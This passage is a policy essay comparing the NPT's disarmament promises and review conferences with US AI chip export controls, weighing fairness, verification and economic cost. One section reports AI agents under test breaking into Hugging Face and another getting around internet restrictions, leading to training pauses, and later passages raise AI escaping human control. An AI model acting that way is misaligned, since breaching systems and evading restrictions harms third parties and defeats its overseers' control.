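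The most reasonable reading lies between Ford's and the Court's. In a 1969 case about the North Sea seabed, the Court held that negotiations must be meaningful, which they are not if one side insists on its own position without considering any change. By that test, a nuclear power breaks Article VI if it refuses to negotiate or won't consider changing its position, but not merely because the talks fail.

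No court has applied such a test. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear devices, brought cases against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward, because the other six states had not accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. In 2016 the Court dismissed all three, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

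### The record in warheads

| Date | Nuclear warheads worldwide (estimates) |
|---|---|
| 1968 | about 39,000 |
| 1986 | about 70,300 |
| Early 2018 | 14,485 |
| January 2025 | 12,241 |
| January 2026 | 12,187 |

The figures for 1986 and 2018 come from the Federation of American Scientists, as quoted in Hypertextbook's *Number of Nuclear Warheads*, and the last two figures are from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Most of the warheads in 1968 were American. The US stockpile had peaked in 1967 at 31,255 warheads, according to the Pentagon.

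The nuclear powers continued the arms race for the first 18 years after the treaty opened for signature, and the world's arsenals grew by about 80 percent. Arsenals have shrunk by 83 percent since their peak, but Article VI probably accounts for only a little of that reduction. Most of it followed the end of the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow had their own reasons to get rid of weapons that were expensive and no longer useful.

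The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling slightly, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). Military stockpiles, the weapons available for use, rose by about 130 in a year to 9,745. According to the country figures from SIPRI (2026), roughly 90 of the 130 are Russian, and they partly reflect a revised estimate rather than new weapons. The one-year rise is therefore weak evidence of a turning point.

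Governments' plans are better evidence. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, from about 600 warheads to 620 over the year, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). President Macron announced in March 2026 that he had ordered an increase in France's arsenal and that France would stop publishing its size. Britain had already raised its ceiling from 225 warheads to 260 and stopped publishing its numbers. SIPRI expects the world total to start rising in the coming years.

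New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, is also gone. Signed in 2010, it held each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it, which left the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years, as Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) observes.

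Each government has an explanation. Russia proposed that it and the United States keep to the old limits for another year. The United States wants talks that include all five nuclear-weapon states. China's disarmament director, Sun Xiaobo, said in April that his country had no interest in such talks, and accused the country with the largest arsenal of trying to shift its responsibilities onto others. He plainly meant the United States, although by SIPRI's count Russia has more warheads, 5,420 to 5,042. A lawyer applying the 1969 test could find fault with all three governments.

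### The review conference of 2026

The parties spent four weeks in New York that spring reviewing the treaty. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said he would not put the final draft forward for adoption because he saw no consensus. It was the third review in a row to end without an agreed document.

Many accounts blame the failure of the 2026 review conference on the dispute over Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded plants. Goodman thinks all three failed conferences deadlocked over one regional issue. In 2015 it was a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction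 in the Middle East, and in 2022 it was the Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russia had occupied.

Others think the failure to disarm was the deeper problem. BASIC's *Broken Promises on Disarmament* (2026) argues that the treaty loses authority when pressure falls on Iran, North Korea and possible future proliferators while the nuclear powers modernise their weapons, and that this does more damage than any single crisis. A spokesman for the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, quoted by Geo News (2026), blamed the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies. Iran's UN mission, which had an obvious interest in drawing attention away from Iran, also blamed them and said the treaty had no future without disarmament, according to Iran International's *Iran says excessive US demands push NPT into free fall*.

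The five nuclear powers had weakened the draft before it failed. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the first version described disarmament as urgent, criticised the expansion of arsenals and called for a successor to New START. It also stated that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Flatoff and Kimball describe the five working together to remove specific commitments, despite quarrelling about nearly everything else. None of these passages survived intact, and the last draft called for "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms control talks.

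Iran is the better explanation for why the conference produced no document. The United States said it had been ready to accept the final draft, and Ireland, speaking also for Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, said many non-nuclear states had shown considerable flexibility. Those states might well have accepted the draft even though the nuclear powers' edits had left it with little on disarmament.

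### What a weakly kept promise was worth

Article VI has still been somewhat useful to non-nuclear states. It gives them a standard that the nuclear powers accepted in writing and a regular meeting at which to apply it. In 2000 they got the nuclear powers to agree to thirteen practical steps, including bringing the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests into force. At the 2026 conference the United States tried to remove support for that treaty from the draft, but the large majority of states that favour it stopped the attempt. In his opening statement, the American delegate also acknowledged that all five nuclear-weapon states have responsibilities under Article VI, while criticising China's build-up.

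The five nuclear powers spent weeks deleting phrases, which suggests that the phrases put some pressure on them. But that pressure comes from embarrassment, and a government willing to be embarrassed can ignore the standard. The review conference can't rule that a state has broken the treaty, and the next one is not until 2031. The failed draft would have set aside time at that conference for states to question the nuclear powers in person about their reports on their own arsenals.

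Malaysia has no such standard or meeting for chips. Its trade minister can object that it is unfair for American companies to build ever larger data centres while Malaysian ones wait for licences, but he can't cite an American promise that this breaks.

Other states can also use a promise against the government that made it. When the United States asks non-nuclear states to accept stricter inspections, they can answer that it has not kept its own promise to pursue disarmament. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil said it would accept no further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament. BIS never promised to limit American computing, so other states cannot accuse it of breaking such a promise.

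### Does disarmament make others more restrained?

If broken promises on disarmament led other states to seek the bomb, Article VI would matter a great deal to the treaty's survival. In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012), Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist at the Monterey Institute, examines this "linkage hypothesis". He compares the arguments on each side, without a statistical test, and works out what evidence would help to decide between them.

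His policy brief for the same journal, the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, distinguishes two ways the link could work. A nuclear power's conduct might directly push another state to build weapons, or it might make other states less willing to help enforce the rules, making it easier for a third state to cheat. Brazil's refusal of stricter terms is an example of the second, since Brazil was withholding cooperation, not threatening to build a bomb.

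Knopf then looks at five things that could produce a link or prevent one: security, bargaining within the treaty, norms, domestic politics and the psychology of leaders. He finds that neither side's argument holds in every case. Sceptics say, for instance, that states seek the bomb because of regional rivals, so American and Russian arsenals are irrelevant. But sometimes the regional rival is also a nuclear-weapon state, and Indian officials have often cited China's bomb as a reason for theirs. Knopf reasons that if the sceptics are right only in some cases, there must be some link overall.

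He expects disarmament to have a positive but modest overall effect. The strongest reason he finds to expect any effect is fairness. People react strongly when they think someone has broken a bargain, and may refuse to cooperate even when cooperating would serve their interests.

Some critics fear that cuts to the American arsenal could instead encourage proliferation, because Japan and South Korea rely on American nuclear protection and might want their own weapons if they lost faith in it. Knopf replies that in his research on security guarantees, allies judged American promises mainly by the quality of their relationship with the United States, and less by the number of warheads.

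Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown, rejects the link altogether. In *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation* (2016), he argues that security, economics and politics drive other states' decisions, and that American nuclear policy explains little once he accounts for these. His statistical tests use the size of the US arsenal. Knopf replies, in effect, that this is the wrong measure, because non-nuclear states care less about warhead numbers than about signs that the nuclear powers mean to keep their weapons forever. On this view, ratifying the test ban would matter more to them than scrapping a thousand old bombs.

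Kroenig is probably right about the decision to build a bomb. Non-nuclear states kept joining the treaty while arsenals grew towards 70,000 warheads, and North Korea, the only member to announce its withdrawal, left for reasons other than slow disarmament. Knopf's case is stronger on the narrower question of which states help enforce and strengthen the rules. Chip controls depend heavily on such help, since BIS wants Malaysian and Singaporean officials to look for smuggled servers.

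### Has anyone limited their own computing?

No US chip rule limits how much computing power American companies may own or use. The terms for selling H200s to China even protect American supply. The closest thing to restraint in 2026 came from the AI companies.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September, after an agent got around internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

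These were real sacrifices for a company in a race. But OpenAI had no obligation to anyone to pause, and it decided when to stop and would decide when to start again. It also kept its chips, and the pause brought a Brazilian company waiting for a licence no closer to getting one.

Between the two pauses, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the whole industry to slow down. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) treated these as significant new commitments. But they only let outsiders observe a company, and don't stop it from doubling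 its computing power. Coordinating the pace of development would be closer to arms control, but competitors would have to agree to it.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. No foreign government is a party, so Indonesia could not complain of a breach the way it can with Article VI.

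Of these measures, the one that appears most promising for excluded states is the dialogue that the United States and China announced on 25 September, after President Xi's visit to Washington. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian newspaper commentary, reports that the governments would exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and set up a channel for telling each other about incidents. The commentary compares the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, but notes that the United States and China have not agreed what counts as an AI incident. They also still disagree about whether export controls are legitimate, and BIS tightened those controls in November, when the next exchange was due.

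The United States and the Soviet Union also negotiated their arms limits without other countries, but both had signed the NPT, including Article VI. On the day the treaty opened for signature, President Johnson announced that the two had agreed to hold talks on limiting strategic missiles. Those talks counted towards a duty they would owe to every party under Article VI, so Mexico could ask about their progress at a review conference. Under the present arrangement, the United States and China could agree to slow down or to stop talking, and no third country would be entitled to an explanation. In September, leaders of 20 countries and the EU called for a broader system, but neither the United States nor China signed their declaration.

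### If the lead is the purpose

The United States restricts chips to stay ahead. Supporters of the controls can therefore say that a promise of restraint would defeat the controls' purpose by giving up that lead. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the country should have as large a lead as possible in key technologies.

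The nuclear powers had less to lose from such a promise. If the United States cut its arsenal from 5,000 warheads to 1,500, it would have the same advantage over Malaysia, which has none. A lead in computing depends on the ratio of one side's chips to the other's. If American companies had ten million advanced chips and Chinese companies had one million, an agreement limiting the Americans to five million would cut their lead from ten to one to five to one.

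The prospect of China building more computing power is a good argument against an American promise to cut its own, but a weaker one against a promise like Article VI, which commits the nuclear powers to negotiate limits and allows them to insist that their rivals accept the same ones. In 1968 the United States had about three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union and agreed to talks anyway, partly because the Soviet Union was catching up fast. An American government that expected China to overcome the chip controls within a few years might agree to talks for a similar reason.

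The argument also applies mainly to China. BIS requires licences for Malaysia and Brazil because it fears chips will be diverted, and has not claimed that the United States must stay ahead of either country. The United States could promise them something other than a smaller American lead, such as a guaranteed supply of chips if they prevent diversion.

Controls meant to make AI safer would be easier to combine with a promise of restraint. Suppose the United States said it was restricting chips because very capable AI systems might escape human control. That danger would exist wherever companies trained such systems, including California. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, belonged to an American company. Limiting only other countries' computing would address only part of the danger, so excluded states could reasonably ask the United States to accept limits too. They would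 also benefit directly from American restraint, because an accident in California could harm people in Jakarta.

Some people who worry about safety would still want the United States to keep its lead. On this view, chip controls make restraint possible, because a country two years ahead can stop for six months to fix a problem, while one level with its rival may feel it can't. The reasoning is sound but incomplete, since the United States could equally use its lead to go faster. Indonesia would have grounds to accept the argument only if the United States committed in advance to slow down under stated conditions and let an outsider check that it did.

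The Trump administration has not justified its controls this way. The dangers BIS cites for the November rule come from what other people might do with the chips. According to the Tribune, Trump has called the broader alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote before Xi's visit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is".

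## Is it costlier to go without AI chips than without nuclear weapons?

Sweden worked towards an atomic bomb in the 1950s and 1960s, gave the project up and ratified the NPT in 1970. By the 1990s reactors supplied nearly half of its electricity. Renouncing the weapon had cost Swedish industry little and saved the government a good deal of money. The Brookings Institution's *Atomic Audit* put American spending on nuclear weapons up to 1996 at about $5.5 trillion. States that renounced the weapon gave up security, or the hope of it, which mattered far more to South Korea, with a hostile neighbour, than to Uruguay.

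A state that cannot get AI chips loses their civilian uses along with the military ones. The same H100 can run software that looks for tumours in hospital scans, checks bank payments for fraud or sorts an army's drone footage, so nobody can withhold the chip from the army and still sell it to everyone else in the country. Critics of the controls therefore expect countries to resent exclusion from chips more than they resented the NPT, because losing access to chips makes them poorer. The controls do block civilian uses, but it is harder to determine how much poorer this makes a country, and for many countries the loss is probably small at present.

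### Telling the hospital from the army

Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have managed to limit some technologies by agreement. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe use two variables to explain why states can limit some technologies and not others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell civilian activity from military activity. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether its civilian and military versions share a production process, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly one version can be converted into the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it is highest for cheap technologies with many uses.

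Both variables affect inspections. If a bomb factory looks like a fuel factory, other governments will want to go inside. If the technology is in everything, an inspector who goes inside will see far more than the agreement covers, and the host will want to keep the door shut. A technology that is both hard to tell apart and widely used falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where no inspection is thorough enough for one side and discreet enough for the other. They checked this against 24 military technologies, and these five show the pattern:

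| Technology | Are civilian and military uses easy to tell apart? | How widely is it used? | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets since 1970 | Yes | Narrowly | Limits on missiles, verified in several ways |
| Aircraft | Yes | Widely | Limits, with restricted inspections |
| Nuclear technology | No | Narrowly | The NPT, with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical technology | No | Narrowly by armed forces, widely by industry | A ban, with intrusive inspections |
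| Cyber weapons | No | Widely | Nothing |

Peaceful and military nuclear technology are considered hard to tell apart because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The US State Department concluded in 1968 that the countries with the most developed peaceful programmes would be nearest to a weapon. So nuclear power does not separate from nuclear weapons as neatly as a simple contrast with AI would suggest, and inspectors had to tell the two apart. Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments could let inspectors in because a reactor site reveals little about a country's tanks or its other industries. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but they were worried only about nuclear know-how.

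They predict that AI will fall into the dead zone. Inspectors won't be able to tell military AI from civilian AI without studying its inner workings, and few governments would allow that because AI will be built into so many weapons and products.

Applying this to chips is an inference, because the study covers weapons and leaves out components such as microprocessors. Vaynman and Volpe note that most of the technologies they left out would be widely used, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, and that no international agreement limits them. But they add that states had little to gain from limiting them, so the lack of agreements doesn't prove much.

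The inference still looks right when applied to an actual inspection. An inspector can count the fuel at Malaysia's research reactor. To show that a data centre in Kuala Lumpur did no military work, the inspector would have to examine what its customers were running, including a bank's fraud models, a hospital's patient records and perhaps the defence ministry's logistics. The finding might be out of date by the end of the day, since an operator can move a chip from one job to another in minutes.

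BIS mostly regulates things it can check without reading anyone's data, such as who owns the company, where the chips are going and how much computing power is involved. These are only rough indicators of military use.

Heavy civilian use alone did not prevent a bargain over chemical weapons. Chemicals are in almost every industry, but in 1993 many governments still agreed to let inspectors into chemical plants, after companies had pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets. It probably helped that armies had only a few specialised uses for chemical weapons, whereas they are likely to use AI more widely. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules on how states use them rather than on what states own.

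### How much of the economy is at stake

Nuclear power supplies about 9 percent of the world's electricity, down from about 17 percent in the mid-1990s, and countries without it can easily use other sources. Ghana, which has no power reactor, relies mainly on gas and hydroelectric dams. The nearest substitute for an advanced AI chip is a larger number of weaker chips, which use more power and are harder to run together.

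AI computing is also concentrated in very few countries. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters, the large groups of chips that do most AI work, and China had 15 percent. Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, had become marginal. Epoch's list covers only part of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the ranking is fairly certain.

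Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent early in 2024, according to Epoch AI. These figures count by owner, so an American company's data centre in Johor counts as American, although a count by location would put it in Malaysia. *Compute Forecast*, from the forecasting project Europe 2031, uses Epoch's ownership data to estimate China's share at about 11 percent, measured by electrical power. It assumes that the countries outside the United States, China and Europe, where about 70 percent of the world's people live, will together have about 11 percent by the end of the decade.

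That forecast already allows for some very large plans, including 5 gigawatts in the UAE and 2.5 gigawatts in Brazil, though not all of them will be built.

It is much harder to estimate how much a country loses by having a small share of computing. In *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Their model of the world economy relies on three assumptions about each country: how much of its work is in sectors that AI can affect, how well prepared it is to use AI, and how good its access to the necessary data and technology is. A country where most people farm has less office work for AI to speed up, so it would gain less even if chips were free. Cerutti and colleagues found that better preparation and access would narrow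 the gap but were unlikely to close it.

The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) estimated that AI could add nearly $1 trillion to Southeast Asia's economic output over a decade. Four of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 are in that region. But that gain would come from using AI, and a Thai insurer can use AI on rented computers in another country. Licence refusals would cost Southeast Asia some fraction of the $1 trillion, and neither study shows how much.

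### Fifty thousand chips

The Diffusion Rule's quota, about 50,000 H100-equivalents over three years for each middle-tier country, gives a more concrete idea of what rationing would have meant. In March 2025, two months after BIS issued the rule, a single American site already had about 200,000 chips. This was Colossus, the data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI had built in under a year. Most of its chips were H100s or H200s, which have the same TPP, so the comparison is straightforward:

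50,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.25

India's allowance of AI chips through the end of 2027 would have equaled a quarter of the chips at one company's site in Memphis, or half if India had signed an agreement with the US government.

The quota was also the same for every middle-tier country, whatever its size. Switzerland would have had one chip for every 180 people and India one for every 29,000. The quota would also have shrunk quickly as a share of the world's computing. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and says it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Fifty thousand chips is 0.3 percent of that total and would be less than 0.03 percent after two more years of such growth.

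These figures make the rule look harsher than it was, because the data centres of trusted cloud providers didn't count towards the quota. The five big American companies own 71 percent of the 17.1 million, or about 2.4 million H100-equivalents each on average. With trusted status, each could have put 7 percent of that in India:

2,400,000 × 0.07 ≈ 170,000

So one such company could have installed more than three times India's quota in India. The rule allowed a lot of computing there, provided that Indians didn't own most of it. That condition would hardly have affected an Indian hospital, but it would have mattered to an Indian company hoping to compete with Microsoft, or to a government that didn't want its tax records on an American company's servers.

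### Does the nuclear comparison fit at all?

Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue that nuclear non-proliferation is a poor model for governing AI. They give three reasons in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas the most politically important use of nuclear fission is the bomb. AI also has no input that a group of suppliers can keep from everyone else, as they can with plutonium and enriched uranium. Finally, even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

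The paper's point about generality is plainly right. As support, the paper notes that nuclear power provides less than 10 percent of the world's energy, but the case is stronger than that figure suggests. Nuclear power provides roughly 10 percent of the world's electricity and about half that share of its total energy.

Horowitz and Kahn's point about inputs is weaker than it looks. Many countries have uranium in the ground, but few have the industry to enrich it, and few have the industry to make leading AI chips. Almost all of those chips come from one company, TSMC in Taiwan, so their supply is currently more concentrated than that of enriched uranium. Horowitz and Kahn reply that the concentration is temporary, that smugglers have got large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, and that better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. Any of these could eventually defeat the controls,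 but none helps a Malaysian company that needs chips next spring.

AI's value increases gradually with computing power, so a country with 40,000 chips instead of 50,000 loses far less than a country that goes without nuclear weapons. But under the NPT, a country had to renounce only nuclear weapons, and only once. Because chips improve every year or two, a state that needs licenses to buy them has to keep applying, and it can fall a little further behind each time approval is slow.

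Horowitz and Kahn think standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization are better models for governing AI. But aviation standards work because every country wants aircraft to land safely everywhere. They offer no guidance on keeping a technology from a rival, which is what BIS is trying to do.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case and partly defends the comparison. She accepts that the two technologies differ greatly, but argues that comparing them can still be useful when it shows that a policy won't transfer. She also notes that a club of advanced states controlling chips could harden the division between rich and poor countries, as critics have long said the nuclear regime does.

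### Is the exclusion unjust?

Some of those critics object on grounds of fairness, regardless of the measured loss. *Silicon Borders*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, makes this case against the restrictions that a dominant power imposes on AI infrastructure by itself, which it calls silicon borders. It first argues that the AI market tends towards a few giant companies, because training a leading model is extremely expensive, serving one more user costs almost nothing, and each user supplies data that can improve the next model. A country that is shut out early may therefore find it hard to catch up.

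The essay then draws on three political philosophers. Aaron James holds that international trade is a cooperative practice in which everyone is owed fair gains, and he criticises strict patent rules for putting developing countries at a disadvantage. The essay suggests that chip controls may do the same. Laura Valentini argues that economic systems can be coercive, and that coercion needs a justification that the people subject to it could accept. Charles Beitz argues that countries whose economies depend on one another have duties of justice to one another. The essay extends this to AI infrastructure, arguing that it is becoming as necessary as energy or water.

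James's argument seems the most damaging to the current rules. A security measure can be fair in his sense even if it hurts some traders, but the November 2026 rule also favours American-owned data centres in Malaysia over local ones. BIS can say that it trusts companies that American law can easily reach, but the rule still gives those companies a market advantage.

The charge of coercion, like Kumar's complaint, is stronger against the foreign direct product rule than against a company that simply declines to sell. Even against the rule, the essay's objection applies only if the effects are severe enough, and there is still little evidence that they are. The comparison with water has a different weakness. Unlike the water in the Nile, the H100 was made by engineers and investors, who have some claim to decide who gets it.

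The Cairo Review essay also sets out the case for the controls. They may keep dangerous tools from hostile governments, and an American lead may leave time to develop AI safely. The essay responds that claims of justice are not just interests to weigh against security, that Nvidia has redesigned chips to fit within the limits, and that governments can abuse emergency powers. Its point about justice is incomplete, because people in Taiwan also have a just claim not to be attacked. The essay accepts some restrictions, but argues that the United States should restrict only what is truly strategic and check whether the restrictions work.

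Few of these objections apply to the NPT's ban on weapons. Lacking a bomb made no country poorer, and any country that felt coerced could refuse to sign.

### Where licences are not the obstacle

Liberia can buy AI chips without a US licence. Even if the Diffusion Rule had been in force, it could have imported 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027. At about $30,000 each, they would have cost $1.5 billion, more than the Liberian government's annual budget. Colossus drew roughly 300 megawatts with four times as many chips, so Liberia's would have needed about 75 megawatts continuously. That is most of the 88-megawatt capacity of Mount Coffee, the country's main hydroelectric plant.

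Liberia is an extreme case of a common problem. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, and most of the countries that need no licence for advanced chips have bought very few. Shortages of power, capital and skilled engineers limit them well before export controls do. The Cairo Review essay accepts much of this and says that access to AI infrastructure is valuable mainly to countries with the institutions to use it well.

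A licence requirement therefore hurts most in countries that have nearly everything else a data centre needs. Malaysia has the power, the investors and a semiconductor industry, and Brazil has large amounts of renewable electricity. Both could build large data centres now, so a delay in licensing can hold up a project.

Renting AI reduces the loss, even in Malaysia, but a government that relies on it depends on the provider's decisions as well as Washington's. According to the Cairo Review essay, companies tend to cut off more customers than export rules require.

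Open models, which anyone may download and run, offer more independence. Stanford HAI reports that an open model called OLMo 3.1 Think matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, though it has only 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model) and Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many. At the usual two bytes each, OLMo's parameters take up 64 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one H100. Compressed to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, they take up 16 gigabytes and fit on a good gaming card. A hospital in Penang could run that version without needing permission from BIS. However, the models were matched on only several benchmarks, and the hospital would rely on someone else to keep training models and releasing them for free. AI Frontiers further concludes that if open models prove good enough for most business and military work, states will have much less reason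 to stockpile controlled chips. Exclusion would then harm those states less and benefit the United States less.

### How nuclear power looked in 1968

Governments in 1968 expected nuclear technology to become much more important economically than the 9 percent figure implies. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had told science writers in 1954 that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". In the early 1970s the Commission still expected the United States to have about a thousand reactors by the end of the century, but it had only about a hundred.

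These hopes made some governments afraid that the NPT would damage their industry. Konrad Adenauer, the former West German chancellor, called it the Morgenthau Plan squared, after an American wartime proposal to strip Germany of heavy industry. He was wrong about the treaty, and most forecasters overestimated nuclear power. But West Germany still believed in a nuclear future when it ratified the treaty in 1975, so a bargain was possible even when governments expected the economic stakes to be high. Those expectations led governments to insist on written protection for their civilian industry, and Article IV gave them some.

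AI may disappoint in the same way. Malaysian and Brazilian ministers still have to plan around what they expect now, as West German ministers did, but they have no equivalent of Article IV to cite if AI meets those expectations.

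## Why did states accept the treaty, and do those reasons apply to chips?

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Today nine states have nuclear weapons, and nearly every other state has renounced them in the NPT. West Germany wanted written protection for its civilian industry before it ratified. But it also had American troops in the country and Soviet troops across the border, so the promise to protect its industry may not have been the deciding reason it ratified.

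Scholars have offered five main explanations for why states accepted the treaty: their neighbours were accepting it, a superpower protected them, a superpower threatened them, they had never wanted the bomb, or they valued the treaty's promises on civilian nuclear help (Article IV) and disarmament (Article VI). A state that gave up the bomb because it feared American sanctions would probably have given it up even if the treaty had lacked both articles. If most states had similar reasons, chip controls lose little by lacking such terms.

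### Watching the neighbours

In 1963 Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that his country could build nuclear weapons quickly and easily. He said it did not want to, but that this would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. He hoped that an agreement among the great powers would spare his government the decision. Daniel Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (2008) uses the episode to illustrate a model in which pairs of rivals decide whether to arm.

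Argentina and Brazil fit the model well, because each had a nuclear programme that worried the other. Suppose that if only one country has the bomb, it gains 10 points of influence and the other loses 10, and that building the bomb subtracts 4 points from the builder's result. If both build it, the influence cancels out and each ends up 4 points worse off. The table lists Argentina's result first.

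| | Brazil holds back | Brazil arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Argentina holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, +6 |
| **Argentina arms** | +6, −10 | −4, −4 |

Arming gives Argentina 6 instead of 0 if Brazil doesn't arm, and −4 instead of −10 if Brazil does, so Argentina does better by arming either way. Brazil faces the same choice, so both arm and end up with −4, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither armed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone doesn't solve it, because each country would still gain by breaking its word.

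Inspection can solve it. Suppose inspectors have a probability *p* of catching Argentina early enough for Brazil to build a bomb too. If they catch it, Argentina gets −4, and otherwise it gets 6. On average, cheating is worth:

−4*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 10*p*

That is less than 0, the value of holding back, when *p* is above 0.6. Each country then does better by holding back as long as the other does, and neither needs a reward from a great power. But if the rivalry were worth 40 points instead of 10, inspectors would need a better than 90 percent chance of catching a cheat in time. In Verdier's own model, the neighbour doesn't react this way, so the great powers have to provide rewards for joining and penalties for refusing that together are worth at least the 6 points each country could gain by arming alone.

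Latin America offers good evidence that such assurance matters. Argentina and Brazil agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency, several years before either joined the NPT. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed the 1967 treaty that made their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Asterisk describes membership of such a zone, together with the NPT, as a credible signal to neighbours that helped prevent arms races nobody wanted. But Argentina and Brazil arranged their inspections without the NPT, which somewhat weakens their example as evidence for the treaty itself.

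Optimists about the NPT argue that it did the same job worldwide by reducing uncertainty about what other states could do and meant to do. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. But North Korea secretly separated plutonium while it was a member and left before it tested a bomb, and inspectors missed Iraq's programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty probably gave Sweden enough assurance about West Germany, but it gave much less to a country whose neighbour was determined to cheat.

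The payoffs are different for chips. Suppose that advanced chips are worth 6 points each to Malaysia and Indonesia, and that each country loses 1 point when the other has them, because their data centres compete for customers. Malaysia's result is listed first in each pair.

| | Indonesia has chips | Indonesia has none |
|---|---|---|
| **Malaysia has chips** | +5, +5 | +6, −1 |
| **Malaysia has none** | −1, +6 | 0, 0 |

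Malaysia gains 1 point if Indonesia is excluded but loses 6 if Malaysia itself is excluded. If Washington refused both countries, each would drop from 5 points to 0. In the nuclear table, by contrast, both countries rise from −4 to 0 when both show restraint.

These figures are invented, but changing one of them would reverse the result. If each country lost 7 points when the other had chips, instead of 1, both would end up at −1 if both had chips and at 0 if neither did. Each would still be tempted to get chips alone, so they would be in the same position as Argentina and Brazil, and a mutual ban under inspection would help them both. Assurance can support chip controls only where governments fear a neighbour's AI more than they value their own.

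China's rivals come closest to getting a similar security benefit from chip controls. Japan and India are safer if the Chinese army has less computing power, which may be part of the reason Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment. But neither country gives up any chips, and China receives no assurance about either. Brazil has no comparable worry about data centres in Argentina. Even if it did, it would learn little from the controls, because suppliers file their monthly reports under the November 2026 rule with BIS, not with other governments.

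A danger that crossed borders, such as an AI system that escaped human control, could give third countries a reason to want general restraint, but they would want it to cover American data centres too.

### Protection by a nuclear power

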